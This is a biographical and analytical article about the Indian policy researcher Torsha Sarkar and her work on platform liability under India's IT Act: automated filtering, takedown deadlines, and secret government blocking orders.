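# The career and published work of Torsha Sarkar

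## Who is Torsha Sarkar, and what has her career been?

Torsha Sarkar is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who writes about the regulation of online platforms. Most of her published work is about when a company such as Facebook or Twitter should be legally responsible for what its users post. In December 2018 the Indian government proposed rules that made two parts of that question urgent: how many hours a company should have to remove a post after an official order, and whether it should have to run software that looks for unlawful posts before anyone complains. Sarkar studied both questions at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a research group in Bengaluru. She later joined the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) at National Law University Delhi as a project manager.

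Lawyers call these companies intermediaries, meaning services that carry or host other people's content. As well as social media, the term covers internet providers, search engines, web hosts and online marketplaces. A rule written with Facebook in mind will usually bind a small discussion forum too. The usual name for the field is "intermediary liability".

### Education and posts

Sarkar holds a combined degree in business administration and law (B.B.A. LL.B.) from National Law University Odisha in eastern India, and an LL.M. in Law and Technology, cum laude, from Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The Centre for Communication Governance's staff page, *Torsha Sarkar*, lists both degrees without giving years.

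That page also gives her time as a researcher at CIS as four years. The Centre for Internet and Society's author page, *Torsha Sarkar*, lists items posted under her name from 16 August 2019 to 15 December 2021, a span of two years and four months. If she worked there for four continuous years, about twenty months of that time fall outside this span. The first item is her essay on the government's proposals and automated filtering. Her report on takedown deadlines and a piece about Twitter's suspension of Indian accounts followed in December 2019. The two items from 2021 are on other subjects, one on risk ratings for the media market and the other on data systems and gender.

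Sources give different titles for Sarkar's job at CIS. The byline of her August 2019 essay, *Rethinking the intermediary liability regime in India*, lists her as a Policy Officer at CIS and an Associated Scholar of CyberBRICS, a project that compares digital policy across Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. CCG uses "Researcher" for the whole period. No dated source shows whether one title replaced the other or both described the same job.

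Two undated profiles of Sarkar, both titled *Torsha Sarkar*, are outdated because they list CIS as her current employer. One is a contributor page at Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, and the other is from the International Institute of Communications, a membership body for communications policy. Both mention only her Odisha degree. CCG's profile describes her work at CIS in the past tense and adds the degree from Tilburg, so it must be the latest of the three. She probably finished at Tilburg after the other two organisations wrote their profiles, though a short biography can leave a degree out.

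The first dated sign of Sarkar at the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) is from October 2025. On 7 October, CCG invited people on Bluesky to an online conversation between Sarkar and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. On 13 October, it reported that the session had gone well. The announcement names Bhatia's employer but not Sarkar's. Organisations tend to write about their own staff this way, but it does not prove that she held a position at CCG. No newer position has turned up, nor has any CCG publication with her name on it, though CCG lists its recent output without naming authors.

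The conversation took place at the Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum (APrIGF), an annual meeting on internet policy. It was about how chatbots built on large language models are restricted from discussing certain topics. According to the programme entry, APrIGF's *Local Bots, Global Norms*, companies in richer countries run most of these chatbots. Critics accuse them of bringing English-speaking norms into places where those norms fit badly, suppressing legitimate content and leaving users few ways to complain. The half-hour session was to ask who should set the rules for what chatbots can discuss, and whether companies consider regional languages when writing them. The entry also compares the issue with older disputes over social media, where the complaint was likewise that a few foreign firms made the rules. Sarkar had written about those disputes at CIS.

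### The two centres and their funders

CIS is a non-profit that studies the internet and digital technology from academic and policy perspectives. Platform regulation is one of its many subjects, which also include disability access, intellectual property, open data, telecommunications, privacy and cyber-security. It publishes research and responds to government consultations.

On the page for Sarkar's takedown report, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) disclosed that it receives research grants from Facebook India. It gave no sums or dates and did not say whether any grant paid for the report. Facebook had a stake in how long Indian law would give it to remove content, but the report also recommended compulsory transparency reporting, which would have given Facebook more to do. CIS partnered with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an organisation concerned with the legal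 freedoms of civil society, on two October 2020 briefing papers that Sarkar co-wrote.

CCG is a research centre at National Law University Delhi. According to the university's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*, it was founded in 2013 to get Indian law schools to engage more seriously with information law and policy. Its staff take part in public consultations, contribute to parliamentary committees, teach short courses and maintain databases of privacy judgments.

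Outside organisations fund at least some of CCG's reports. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, supported Tavishi and Shobhit S.'s *Platform Transparency under the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, supported *Operationalising AI Safety* by Dash, Choudaha and colleagues (2026).

### Collaborators

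Sarkar's most frequent co-author is Gurshabad Grover, a technologist and legal researcher who led CIS's research on internet governance and civil liberties. They wrote both of the October 2020 briefing papers, *Platforms as Gatekeepers* by themselves and *Censorship* with Matam Manogna and Kanav Khanna. Together, the papers cover content removals by the state and by platforms, as well as the criminal law on speech.

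Grover also edited Sarkar's takedown report, *A deep dive into content takedown timeframes* (2019), with Elonnai Hickok and Akriti Bopanna. Sarkar is the only author, with Keying Geng and Merrin Muhammed Ashraf credited as research assistants and Tanaya Rajwade as a contributor of "inputs". Grover and Hickok were among those who wrote CIS's formal response to the December 2018 proposals, and the project grew out of that response. Sarkar recounts that CIS, while preparing it, found no research to support a compulsory 24-hour limit.

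Hickok had already commented on the August 2019 essay, as had Arindrajit Basu, a lawyer at CIS who works on geopolitics and the constitutional side of technology. Rathi, Basu and Soni (2020) in turn thank Sarkar for reviewing their report.

### The law she wrote about

India regulates platforms through the Information Technology Act of 2000, which predates social media and does not mention it. Section 79 gives intermediaries "safe harbour", or protection from liability for what their users post. Without it, a company could face civil suits and criminal charges over those posts.

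The protection has conditions, which *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on disinformation, sets out in order:

1. The intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or stay passive: it must not start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents.
2. It must follow the intermediary rules, which the government makes under the Act.
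3. It must remove unlawful content once it has "actual knowledge" of it, or once a government body notifies it.
4. It must not help to bring about the unlawful act.

The second condition matters most for Sarkar's subject. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes those rules and can make safe harbour harder to qualify for by changing them, without a new Act of Parliament.

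A company that loses safe harbour pays a penalty only if someone takes it to court and shows that the content was illegal, that the company shares liability for it and that the protection does not apply. As of the 2025 chapter, no Indian court had issued a final ruling holding a platform liable in this way. But so many kinds of speech are criminal in India that companies have good reason not to risk going to court.

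In one early case, police arrested the managing director of Baazee.com, an auction site owned by eBay, because a user had listed an illicit video clip for sale. Parliament expanded Section 79 in 2008, and the intermediary rules of 2011 gave companies 36 hours to take down offending content after learning of it.

Evidence of over-removal, in which companies take down lawful content to avoid liability, appeared almost at once. Sarkar and Grover recount that in 2011 the researcher Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven intermediaries, and six removed more than the notices could justify. The sample was small, but the flaws were evident from the notices themselves.

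The Supreme Court narrowed the duty in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*. It upheld Section 79 but read two limits into it. An intermediary is required to act only after receiving a court order or government notice, so a private complaint no longer puts safe harbour at risk. The order or notice must also rest on a ground in Article 19(2) of the Constitution, which lists the permitted grounds for restricting free speech, such as public order, defamation and the security of the state. The Court also struck down Section 66A of the Act, which had made "grossly offensive" messages a crime.

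The government can also act more directly under Section 69A, by ordering an intermediary to block content to protect India's defence, security, sovereignty, integrity, public order or friendly relations with other states, or to prevent incitement to related offences. Sarkar points out that this list omits decency and morality, which can support a removal order under Section 79. Disobeying a blocking order carries heavier penalties, though, including a possible fine and up to seven years in prison. Rules made in 2009 generally require notice and a hearing, which the government may skip in an emergency, and keep the orders confidential. The central government sent 13,660 blocking orders to Twitter (now X) alone between 2018 and October 2023, according to *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*.

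MeitY published its draft amendment to the intermediary rules in December 2018, after a year in which rumours on WhatsApp had set off a series of lynchings. The government's stated concerns were misinformation and hate speech. Three of the proposals drew most of the argument:

- Draft Rule 3(8) cut the takedown deadline from 36 hours to 24, counted from the court order or government notice. Companies were to act "as far as possible immediately", with 24 hours as the outer limit.
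- Draft Rule 3(9) told intermediaries to use automated tools to find and remove "unlawful" content on their own initiative.
- A tracing requirement would have made intermediaries able to identify who had created a given message.

The deadline only sped up the procedure that the Supreme Court had laid down. Filtering departed further from the 2015 judgment, because software would remove posts that no court or official had looked at. Tracing was aimed at messaging services, where thousands of people can forward a rumour before the police hear of it. The rules that the government finally issued in 2021 kept tracing as a duty on large messaging platforms.

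## What did she argue about automated filtering of online content?

In an August 2019 essay for CyberBRICS, Sarkar opposed draft Rule 3(9), which would make intermediaries run filtering software. She briefly called the rule unconstitutional, but her objections were mostly practical. She argued that small companies could not pay for the tools and that the tools would misclassify posts in ways that nobody could question.

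Sarkar and four colleagues had already made most of these arguments in January 2019, in CIS's formal response to the draft, *Response to the Draft of The Information Technology [Intermediary Guidelines (Amendment) Rules]* (Grover, Hickok and colleagues, 2019). They raised the same points about cost, training data and "black boxes", sometimes in nearly the same words. They also set out the constitutional case, which the essay skips, and asked MeitY to delete the clause. The essay is therefore a short version of a team's position, and it is hard to say which arguments began with Sarkar.

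### What she conceded

Sarkar supported some regulation. She thought it unrealistic to keep the internet free of it, given child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda, and the death and rape threats that women receive online. She also agreed with the government that disinformation was a real problem that existing law could not handle. WhatsApp had introduced measures against bulk messaging, but she cited a Reuters report that politicians and others could get round them with cheap software. Even the companies seemed to agree that self-regulation was not enough, since Mark Zuckerberg had publicly asked for more government involvement in March 2019.

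WhatsApp, where the rumours behind the lynchings spread, is a weak example for the government. It uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. Grover and colleagues pointed out that such a service cannot filter content without rebuilding its security. Rule 3(9) would therefore have affected public platforms most and done little about the rumours that prompted it.

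### Would the tools work?

On cost, Sarkar objected that the clause treated all intermediaries alike. Content ID, YouTube's system for spotting copyrighted material, began in 2007 and had cost 100 million dollars by 2018. It checks only for copyright violations, far less than a filter for all unlawful content would have to detect, and still makes mistakes. Grover and colleagues give the example of copyright software that disrupted the online broadcast of an acceptance speech by the novelist Neil Gaiman because it had detected images from *Doctor Who*, which the organisers had a licence to use.

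The 100 million dollar figure is the weakest part of the argument about small firms. One of the world's largest video sites spent that much over eleven years, but a forum with a few thousand members would never build such a system. It would rent one, and general-purpose language models have made renting easier. The argument still holds because the forum would need people to check the filter's decisions and answer users whose posts were wrongly removed. It would also have to guess which missed posts might make it lose safe harbour.

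Sarkar's technical argument was about supervised learning, in which people label a large number of examples and the system learns to give similar items the same labels. In her example, a system that has learned to treat nudity as bad will flag the next nude picture, whatever the reason for posting it. A human moderator can weigh the context, but Sarkar wrote that no machine could understand such contextual cues "at this point".

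This claim about what machines can do is now out of date. A large language model can read a post along with the surrounding conversation and a written policy, and it will pick up much that a 2019 filter missed. But her conclusion about Rule 3(9) doesn't depend on the claim, because whether speech is unlawful in India depends partly on facts outside the post. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* lists several offences in the Indian Penal Code that depend on such facts. For example, publishing a false statement about an election was an offence if the publisher knew or believed it to be false and meant to affect the result. Reading the post more closely won't always show what its author believed. A court can take evidence on that, but neither a filter nor a human moderator can. This is a reason to leave questions of legality to courts rather than to prefer people over software.

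Sarkar compared a filter trained on biased data to a self-driving car that has trained in only one region of a country and learned only that region's driving habits. Grover and colleagues noted that many language systems learned from leading Western newspapers, which may not reflect how people write elsewhere. Joan Barata, in *Submission Regarding the Draft IT Intermediaries Guidelines Proposed in India*, quoted the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, who had warned that automated moderation copes badly with variation in language and culture.

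This worry remains more valid today than the one about context. Newer models learn from far more text in far more languages, but English is still heavily overrepresented. A platform in India has to moderate Hindi, Tamil and Odia, along with mixtures of these and English typed in Latin letters. The gap in performance between English and other languages will differ by model and by language, and a good score in English is little evidence of how well a model handles the others.

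Her last objection concerned accountability. Sarkar accepted that human moderators are biased too, but argued that a user can dispute a human's decision and the moderator can explain it, whereas an AI system is a "black box" that turns inputs into outputs without showing why.

I think she was too kind to human moderation here.

Users of large platforms rarely get to question the person who removed their post. A language model will give reasons for its decision when asked, but they may not be what led to it. Users need a notice, an appeal and someone with the power to restore the post, and a platform can provide or withhold these however it moderates.

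Grover and colleagues had asked that a human always make the final decision, unless research showed that automation was more accurate and fair. Barata's submission gives a reason to doubt how much that would help, because the Special Rapporteur had found that human reviewers tend to defer to the automated system. A company could therefore add a final human review and change few of the outcomes.

### The case for filtering, and a reply

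T. Prashant Reddy, then at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy in New Delhi, defended the clause in *Liability, Not Encryption, Is What India's New Intermediary Regulations Are Trying to Fix*, published in The Wire. Newspapers and broadcasters have always had to answer for what they carry. Reddy argued that legislatures exempted internet companies from that duty, as a kind of subsidy, because they were once startups that could not afford to monitor everything. Now that the companies are rich, Reddy argued, society is free to attach new conditions to the subsidy. Reddy also used Content ID as an example, but to show that large companies could already filter when it suited them.

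Reddy did not think "unlawful" was too vague, since the penal code and other statutes define the offences. Grover and colleagues disagreed, arguing that Indian law makes particular acts unlawful and has no general category of unlawful content. Even with a "banned" book, they said, the offence is publishing or distributing it. Reddy and Sarkar had similar views on small companies. Reddy wanted the government to consider keeping some immunities for startups that lacked the money or data to build filters, because otherwise the rule would entrench the Silicon Valley monopolies.

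In a journal article, *Back to the Drawing Board*, Reddy went further and suggested that the Act might already require filtering. Section 79 protects an intermediary only if it observes "due diligence" and "also" follows the government's guidelines. Reddy read these as two separate duties. The parliamentary committee that insisted on keeping "due diligence" in 2008 had linked the phrase to blocking objectionable content by technical means, so the first duty could include proactive filtering. If that is right, the obligation comes from Parliament, and it matters much less whether MeitY may create it by rule.

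The reply, *Intermediary liability and Safe Harbour*, appeared on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things. The blog's author pages credit it to Anna Liz Thomas and Gurshabad Grover, not Sarkar, and the Centre for Internet and Society's page for Grover dates it to 29 November 2020. Thomas and Grover thank Sarkar for comments, but that does not mean she agreed with everything in it.

They conceded to Reddy that due diligence may well be a separate duty, because otherwise the word "also" would be redundant. But the committee had been considering online marketplaces and auction sites, so its remarks could not support a filtering duty for every intermediary. Their main objection was constitutional. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court had tied an intermediary's knowledge of unlawful content to an official order, whereas under mandatory filtering that knowledge would come from an algorithm.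 They argued that the state is responsible for deciding what is illegal and cannot avoid constitutional limits by delegating that decision to a company. They suggested that due diligence could instead mean regular checks on how a business affects human rights, with heavier duties for larger firms.

Thomas and Grover have the stronger argument on whether a condition on safe harbour can be unconstitutional. Reddy's best answer is that no company has to filter, because it can decline and give up its immunity. But Section 79 also only granted immunity, and the Supreme Court still read free-speech limits into it.

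Their disclosure of CIS's research grants lists Google as well as Facebook. Facebook India also helped to fund a January 2020 CIS event on intermediary liability. Thomas, Saluja and colleagues (2020) wrote up the event in *How Safe is Your Harbour?*, which Grover and Sarkar edited. It is not obvious whether Google and Facebook stood to gain or lose from a filtering rule. Both would have had to comply with it, but they already had filters and many of their smaller rivals did not.

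### The 2021 rules

MeitY dropped the general duty when it issued the final rules in February 2021. Rule 4(4) applies only to "significant social media intermediaries", meaning social media services with more than 5 million registered users in India. They must "endeavour" to use technology to identify depictions of rape or child sexual abuse, and material identical to something a court or the government has already ordered removed. Their measures must be proportionate to users' interests in free speech and privacy. The rule also calls for human oversight and periodic reviews of the tools for accuracy, fairness and bias.

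That August, in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Mohandas and Sarkar (2021) called the new rule more nuanced than the draft and welcomed the change from "shall" to "shall endeavour", which they took to mean best efforts. They still expected companies to remove too much, because terms such as "proportionate" gave little direction. They were also uneasy about the search for identical material. The same video can be unlawful propaganda in one post and evidence in a news report in another, and a matching tool checks only the video. Sarkar's 2019 point about context therefore applies almost unchanged, although matching copies is much easier than judging a new post and an official has at least considered the original.

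The threshold of 5 million users addresses much of her complaint about small firms, though perhaps less than it appears to. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2021) calls the threshold low for a country of 1.3 billion people and says most platforms would reach it. "Most" seems too strong if it includes small forums, but 5 million is under 0.4% of the population, and a service can have that many users long before it has YouTube's budget. Mohandas and Sarkar added that the government can change the number at any time.

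Mohandas and Sarkar wrote that the rules did not require any mechanism for appealing against automated removals, but Rule 4(8) does require large platforms to notify users whose content they remove voluntarily and to let them dispute the decision. They may still have been right about some cases, because it is arguable whether a removal under Rule 4(4) counts as voluntary. Their criticism was also closer to the truth in practice than the text of the rules suggests. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* reports no evidence that platforms were complying with Rule 4(8) more than a year after it took effect, and explains that the penalty is the loss of safe harbour, which is of little use to a company that has already deleted the post.

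### An independent regulator

In the 2019 essay, Sarkar suggested an independent regulator instead, as a compromise between government control and letting companies regulate themselves. She modelled it on a British white paper on online harms, which proposed an arm's-length body to write and enforce codes of conduct for companies. She also mentioned an "internet court" to rule on illegal content. Either would set the rules in public, and trained specialists could settle disputes quickly. She noted that India had set up specialised bodies before, such as the commercial courts Parliament created in 2015 for high-value disputes.

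Sarkar spent a few paragraphs on the proposal and did not say who would appoint the regulator or what would keep it independent of the government, which frequently issues removal orders. Writing codes and judging individual posts are also different jobs, and a body that did both would be judging posts under rules it had written.

Later experience supports her view that something was missing. The 2025 Cambridge chapter praises the safeguards in Rule 4(4) but warns that, without a regulator to enforce them, it is hard to tell whether platforms follow them. Mohan and Devadasan (2023), both at CCG, wrote an earlier version of the chapter under nearly the same title.

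In October 2022, the government amended the rules to let users appeal platforms' decisions to Grievance Appellate Committees, and it set up three of them in January 2023. The government appoints these committees, and the chapter found no public information about how they work or what they have decided. Sarkar had asked for a body that would be independent of the government and work openly.

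## How long did she think platforms should have to remove content?

In her largest single-author study, the takedown report dated 30 November 2019, Sarkar examined the draft's 24-hour takedown deadline, its other main demand on companies' moderation. She concluded that no single time limit could suit every order, and she never proposed a specific limit of her own.

### What she looked at

Sarkar compared five foreign laws and codes, read 19 public submissions on the 2018 draft and asked 16 organisations for interviews. Thirteen declined or did not reply, and she kept the other three, all intermediaries, anonymous. She warned that three interviews could not support policy recommendations, though she later cited two of them in support of a recommendation.

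The five foreign schemes differ in what starts the clock as well as in how long it runs:

| Law or code | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG (Germany, 2017) | A complaint | 24 hours if the post is "manifestly unlawful", otherwise 7 days |
| Terrorist content regulation (EU, proposed 2018) | An order from a national authority | 1 hour |
| Code of conduct on hate speech (EU, 2016, voluntary) | A notification | 24 hours to review most notifications |
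| Abhorrent violent material law (Australia, 2019) | The material being on the service | "Expeditious" removal, with no number of hours |
| Harmful Digital Communications Act (New Zealand, 2015) | A complaint | 48 hours to pass it to the author, who then has 48 hours to respond |

Only the EU's terrorist content regulation resembles the Indian rule, under which an official has already decided that the post must be removed. Under NetzDG, the company decides for itself. Under the Indian rule, a company needs time for other tasks, such as checking that the order rests on a ground the Constitution allows, finding the posts and perhaps objecting. Eight of the organisations whose submissions Sarkar read worried that 24 hours was too short for such checks. Three business groups wanted the deadline paused while a company waited for the government to clarify an order.

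The EU regulation was the closest comparison but also the least tested. The report describes it as "passed in 2019", but the Centre for Internet and Society later added a correction saying that only the European Parliament had passed it and that the EU's institutions were still negotiating the text in May 2020. Sarkar herself acknowledged that she covered no Asian, African or Latin American law. Countries where companies must moderate in many languages might have been more useful comparisons for India than Germany was.

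### Why speed does not show accuracy

Large companies can work fast. Under the EU's hate-speech code, the share of notifications they assessed within 24 hours rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2019, though an assessment can end with the post staying up. Sarkar reports that in the first half of 2018, under NetzDG, Twitter made 97.9% of its removals within 24 hours, YouTube 93.0% and Facebook 76.4%.

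The YouTube row in her table lists 241,827 reported items and 58,297 removals and gives the removal rate as 27.1%, but those figures give 24.1%. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) lists 214,827 complaints, which gives 27.1%. The digits were already swapped in the table Sarkar cited from *NetzDG-Berichte*, by Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann. The error doesn't affect the 24-hour figure.

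Sarkar thought the speed was informative, but pointed out that a company can remove a post quickly and still be wrong to remove it. The companies' reports give the number of removals and the hours they took, but too little context for outsiders to reassess the posts. Wrongly deleting a piece of satire in ten minutes therefore improves a company's figures.

*An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) gives another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 24-hour figures. Google, Facebook and Twitter first check a reported post against their own community guidelines and consider German law only if the post passes. Most of Google's removals came at the first stage. The figures therefore mostly measure how fast companies apply their own rules, which is easier than deciding whether a post is a crime.

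According to the same reports, YouTube rejected nearly three-quarters of complaints and Twitter almost nine in ten, although many critics had predicted that companies facing fines of up to 50 million euros would grant most of them. Heldt concluded that the numbers did not show the over-removal critics had feared, but also found that the reports contained too little information to evaluate the law. Some of the roughly 87,000 items that the two companies removed may still have been lawful.

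Later research found that 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments in a German sample were legal, as were 98.9% of those on YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*. But the researchers could not tell whether the platform, a page's administrator or the user had deleted them. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeats the same project's figure for Sweden, which was 94.6% on both platforms. Sweden had no NetzDG, so the German deadline cannot explain most of the pattern.

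For evidence of over-removal in India, Sarkar relied on a test that Dara carried out at CIS on a Google fellowship and reported in *Intermediary Liability in India* (2011). At that time, a private complaint was enough to trigger the 36-hour deadline. Of the seven intermediaries that received Dara's flawed complaints, only a shopping site refused to comply. Dara had told it to stop selling a brand of nappies because they could cause rashes and so "harm minors", and its lawyers called the complaint frivolous. A news site deleted two reader comments without explanation, including one Dara had posted to say that protesting students should not resort to violence.

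Dara put part of the blame on the short deadline, but haste cannot explain one of the results. A search engine replied that the rules did not apply to it, then removed the three links anyway after seven days, well past the 36-hour limit. A company gains nothing by defending a stranger's post and may face a lawsuit if it does. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society, a different body from the CIS in Bengaluru, describes a similar test from 2004 in which seven of ten Dutch internet providers took down a nineteenth-century essay that was long out of copyright.

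More time would not remove that incentive. Dara's result supports Sarkar's proposals on penalties and on telling users about removals more than it supports a longer deadline. It also concerned private complaints, which stopped triggering a platform's duty to remove content after the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment. Nobody has run the same test with government orders, though a company would presumably find those harder to refuse.

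### Two links or two thousand

The best argument against a uniform deadline came from one of the interviews. A platform with a large Indian user base told Sarkar that one government order might name 2 links and the next 2,000. A single employee working for 24 hours without a break would have 12 hours per link for the first order and about 43 seconds per link for the second. A team of ten would have around seven minutes per link for the second order, and some links may lead to whole accounts with years of posts, or to posts in a language nobody on the team reads.

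A company could hire more people, and the largest ones have, but the example still shows that a deadline in hours means little unless one knows how much work the order involves. Oddly, Sarkar's recommendations vary the deadline by type of content and type of company, but not by the size of the order.

The other two interviews fit her argument less well. A Hindi-language service with about 200,000 users received few orders and expected no trouble meeting a 24-hour deadline. A company working in Indian languages wanted limits of 3 hours for terrorism or waging war against India, 72 hours for threats to public order and 7 days for everything else. Sarkar noted that this second company was relatively small, and that its position contradicted the common claim that short deadlines hurt small firms most. These were the only two small firms she managed to interview, too few to settle the point, and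 a small firm that suddenly received a long order might feel differently.

### What she recommended

Sarkar made six recommendations:

1. The law should have one procedure for removal orders under Sections 79 and 69A, or at least the same safeguards for both.
2. Companies should have to publish transparency reports in a standard format, and the government should review the deadline periodically.
3. Companies should tell users when they remove their posts and give them a way to appeal.
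4. The law should distinguish between intermediaries by their technical role, number of users, turnover and the risk they pose.
5. Penalties should apply only to systematic failures and should reflect what a company can afford.
6. Critical content should have a fixed deadline, and other content a looser one.

She defined critical content as child sexual abuse material and anything that endangers India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state or public order. The company and an oversight authority would work out the time case by case for other content, such as defamation, obscenity and contempt of court. Alternatively, the law could use a notice-and-notice system, in which the company passes a complaint to the author and gives them a chance to contest it. Critics of New Zealand's version warned that forcing people to put their contact details in these notices exposed them to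 harassment, and Sarkar wanted India to leave out that requirement.

There is good evidence for a fast track for some material. Sarkar cites a European Commission assessment which found that a third of links to propaganda from Daesh (Islamic State) spread within an hour of the material's release, and three-quarters within four hours. If a company took a full day to obey a removal order, it would be too late to prevent most of that sharing, even if the order was issued at the moment of release. If anything, these figures support a far shorter deadline than the one she was criticising.

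Her fast track is very broad, though. An official could apply "public order" to posts about a protest as well as to a call to riot. The Indian-language company had given that category 72 hours. Nearly all the grounds for blocking under Section 69A are on Sarkar's critical list, so almost every order under that section would get the fixed deadline. The looser deadline would mainly help people accused of things like defamation or obscenity under Section 79.

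She did not say how long the fixed deadline should be. In its own submission, CCG, which she later joined, had given figures of 24 to 48 hours for threats to sovereignty, state security and possibly public order, and at least 14 days for other content. In *Why should we care about takedown timeframes?*, a follow-up post for CyberBRICS, Sarkar wrote that her research had "not yet found" the right deadline and that she hoped to start a preliminary conversation. This was honest, given how little evidence she had, but it made her proposal hard to use because a rule has to specify a number.

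The follow-up mostly condenses the report, but it explains the fourth recommendation better. Indian law counts cyber cafes as intermediaries. A search engine can stop listing an illegal website, but Sarkar thought it absurd to expect a cyber cafe to respond to a removal order in the same way.

Sarkar wanted transparency reports partly to show how well a given deadline was working. She proposed that they list the number of requests received and granted, who sent them, and how many items were removed, on which platform and in which countries. Her list leaves out how long the company took and whether its decision was upheld on appeal, so nobody could use the reports to judge a deadline.

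Sarkar accepted that the government might not be able to do all this through rules under Section 79. Graded penalties are the clearest example, because the section's only penalty is the loss of safe harbour. Parliament would probably have to change the Act.

### India's deadlines since 2021

MeitY's 2021 rules gave companies 36 hours, not 24, to obey a court or government order. They also sorted intermediaries by size, as Sarkar had suggested, but gave large companies extra duties rather than giving small ones more time.

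On 10 February 2026, MeitY cut the limit to three hours, effective 20 February, as ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) reported. Companies now have two hours from a complaint to remove intimate images posted without consent, down from 24, according to TelecomLive's *Just two hours*. The government presented the amendments as a response to deepfakes, but the three-hour limit covers all unlawful content.

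The Indian-language company had suggested to Sarkar a three-hour deadline for content related to terrorism and waging war. MeitY has applied that deadline to defamation as well. An employee with 2,000 links to check would now have about five seconds for each. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* acknowledges that the new limits may prevent irreversible harm, but warns of opaque censorship and higher barriers for small platforms.

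According to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*, Germany's NetzDG stopped applying to YouTube in August 2023 because the EU's Digital Services Act takes precedence. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously" but doesn't set a deadline in hours.

Sarkar's call for a single procedure has been no more successful. In March 2025 X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked the Karnataka High Court to rule that officials cannot order removals under Section 79. According to JURIST's *India dispatch*, X argued in *X Corp. v. Union of India* that Section 69A and the 2009 blocking rules already provide a way to order removals, with safeguards, while Section 79 only exempts companies from liability. X complained that officials and police were bypassing those safeguards by issuing Section 79 notices with the help of an online portal called Sahyog. The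 large platform that Sarkar interviewed in 2019 had made much the same argument, and had predicted that the draft rules would make the blocking procedure redundant.

The court ruled for the government, holding that X, as an American company with no registered office in India, could not rely on the free-speech rights in Article 19 of the Constitution, which belong to citizens. JURIST's correspondent, an anonymous law student in Mumbai, objected that the court had barely engaged with X's other arguments, and that Article 14, which protects against arbitrary state action, does cover foreign companies. The objection seems fair, because whether Section 79 lets officials order removals at all should not depend on the nationality of the company challenging the orders. X said it would appeal to the Supreme Court.

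The judgment leaves both procedures in place. Sarkar had complained that the blocking rules gave a company at least 48 hours to reply to a request, while the draft rule would give it 24 hours to obey. The 2026 amendment widens that gap by giving companies three hours to obey.

### How much does faster removal help?

When Sarkar wrote, nobody had measured how much a post's reach depends on how soon a platform removes it. Truong and colleagues have since estimated this by simulating about 10,000 accounts, linked by follower data from Twitter. The accounts post and reshare messages, a small share of which are illegal. The researchers varied the average time before the platform removed an illegal message and compared the results with a simulation without removals.

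When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the amount of illegal content and the number of people who saw it by 95 to 100%. When it took one day on average, the number of people who saw the content fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made no real difference. Truong and colleagues used a year of platforms' own reports to an EU database to estimate that actual removal times averaged 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook and 286 for YouTube.

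These results show a drawback of Sarkar's looser track. If a defamatory post stays up for two weeks while the parties argue, most of the people who will ever see it have probably seen it by then. Truong and colleagues suggest a compromise that she did not consider, in which platforms remove the obvious cases at once and show the doubtful ones to fewer people until someone has reviewed them properly.

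The model cannot show what the deadline should be, because it leaves out wrongful removals and so includes only the benefits of speed. In the model, illegal posts are also exactly as appealing as legal ones. If they are more appealing in reality, delay does more harm than the model suggests.

More importantly for India, the simulation measures time from when someone posts the message, whereas a legal deadline runs from when the company receives an order. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms already report acting within a day of being notified, which suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone has flagged the post. If the government orders the removal of a six-day-old post, it could stay up for a total of seven and a half days under the old limit and just over six under the new one, which makes little difference to how many people see it. If the order arrives an hour after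 the post does, the maximum falls from 37 hours to 4, and the model predicts a large benefit.

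## What did she and her co-authors find about censorship by governments and platforms?

Much of Sarkar's joint work at CIS was about people whose posts are subject to a takedown order, which they may never learn about. In *Platforms as Gatekeepers*, an October 2020 briefing paper, Sarkar and Grover objected that the government blocks websites and posts in secret, without hearing from the people who made them. They also objected that platforms remove lawful speech under their own rules while leaving a good deal of abuse online.

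### Blocking without notice

Their main example of government blocking was Dowrycalculator.com, a site run by Tanul Thakur that satirised dowry by suggesting a price for a prospective groom based on his salary and education. In September 2019, visitors began to see a message saying that the Department of Telecommunications had ordered the block. Thakur found out from a tweet. He asked for the order under India's right-to-information law, but MeitY refused, citing Rule 16 of the 2009 blocking rules, which requires "strict confidentiality" about requests, complaints and the action taken on them.

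Sarkar and Grover had already used the case in *Content takedown and users' rights*, a short legal analysis published in The Leaflet in February 2020. They pointed out that Thakur was easy to find because his name and contact details were in the site's domain registration. A joke about dowry also did not obviously fall under any of the grounds in Section 69A, which gives the government its blocking power. The Supreme Court had upheld that section in 2015 partly because officials must record their reasons in writing, which allows people to challenge an order in court, but people cannot contest those reasons if they are not allowed to read them.

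They wanted the government to try to contact the creator before blocking anything, and to let the creator see the order afterwards. Until the law changed, they wanted companies to check that the right official had sent the order and that it rested on a permitted ground. They said companies should refuse any order that failed either check, even though their staff could face prison for disobeying.

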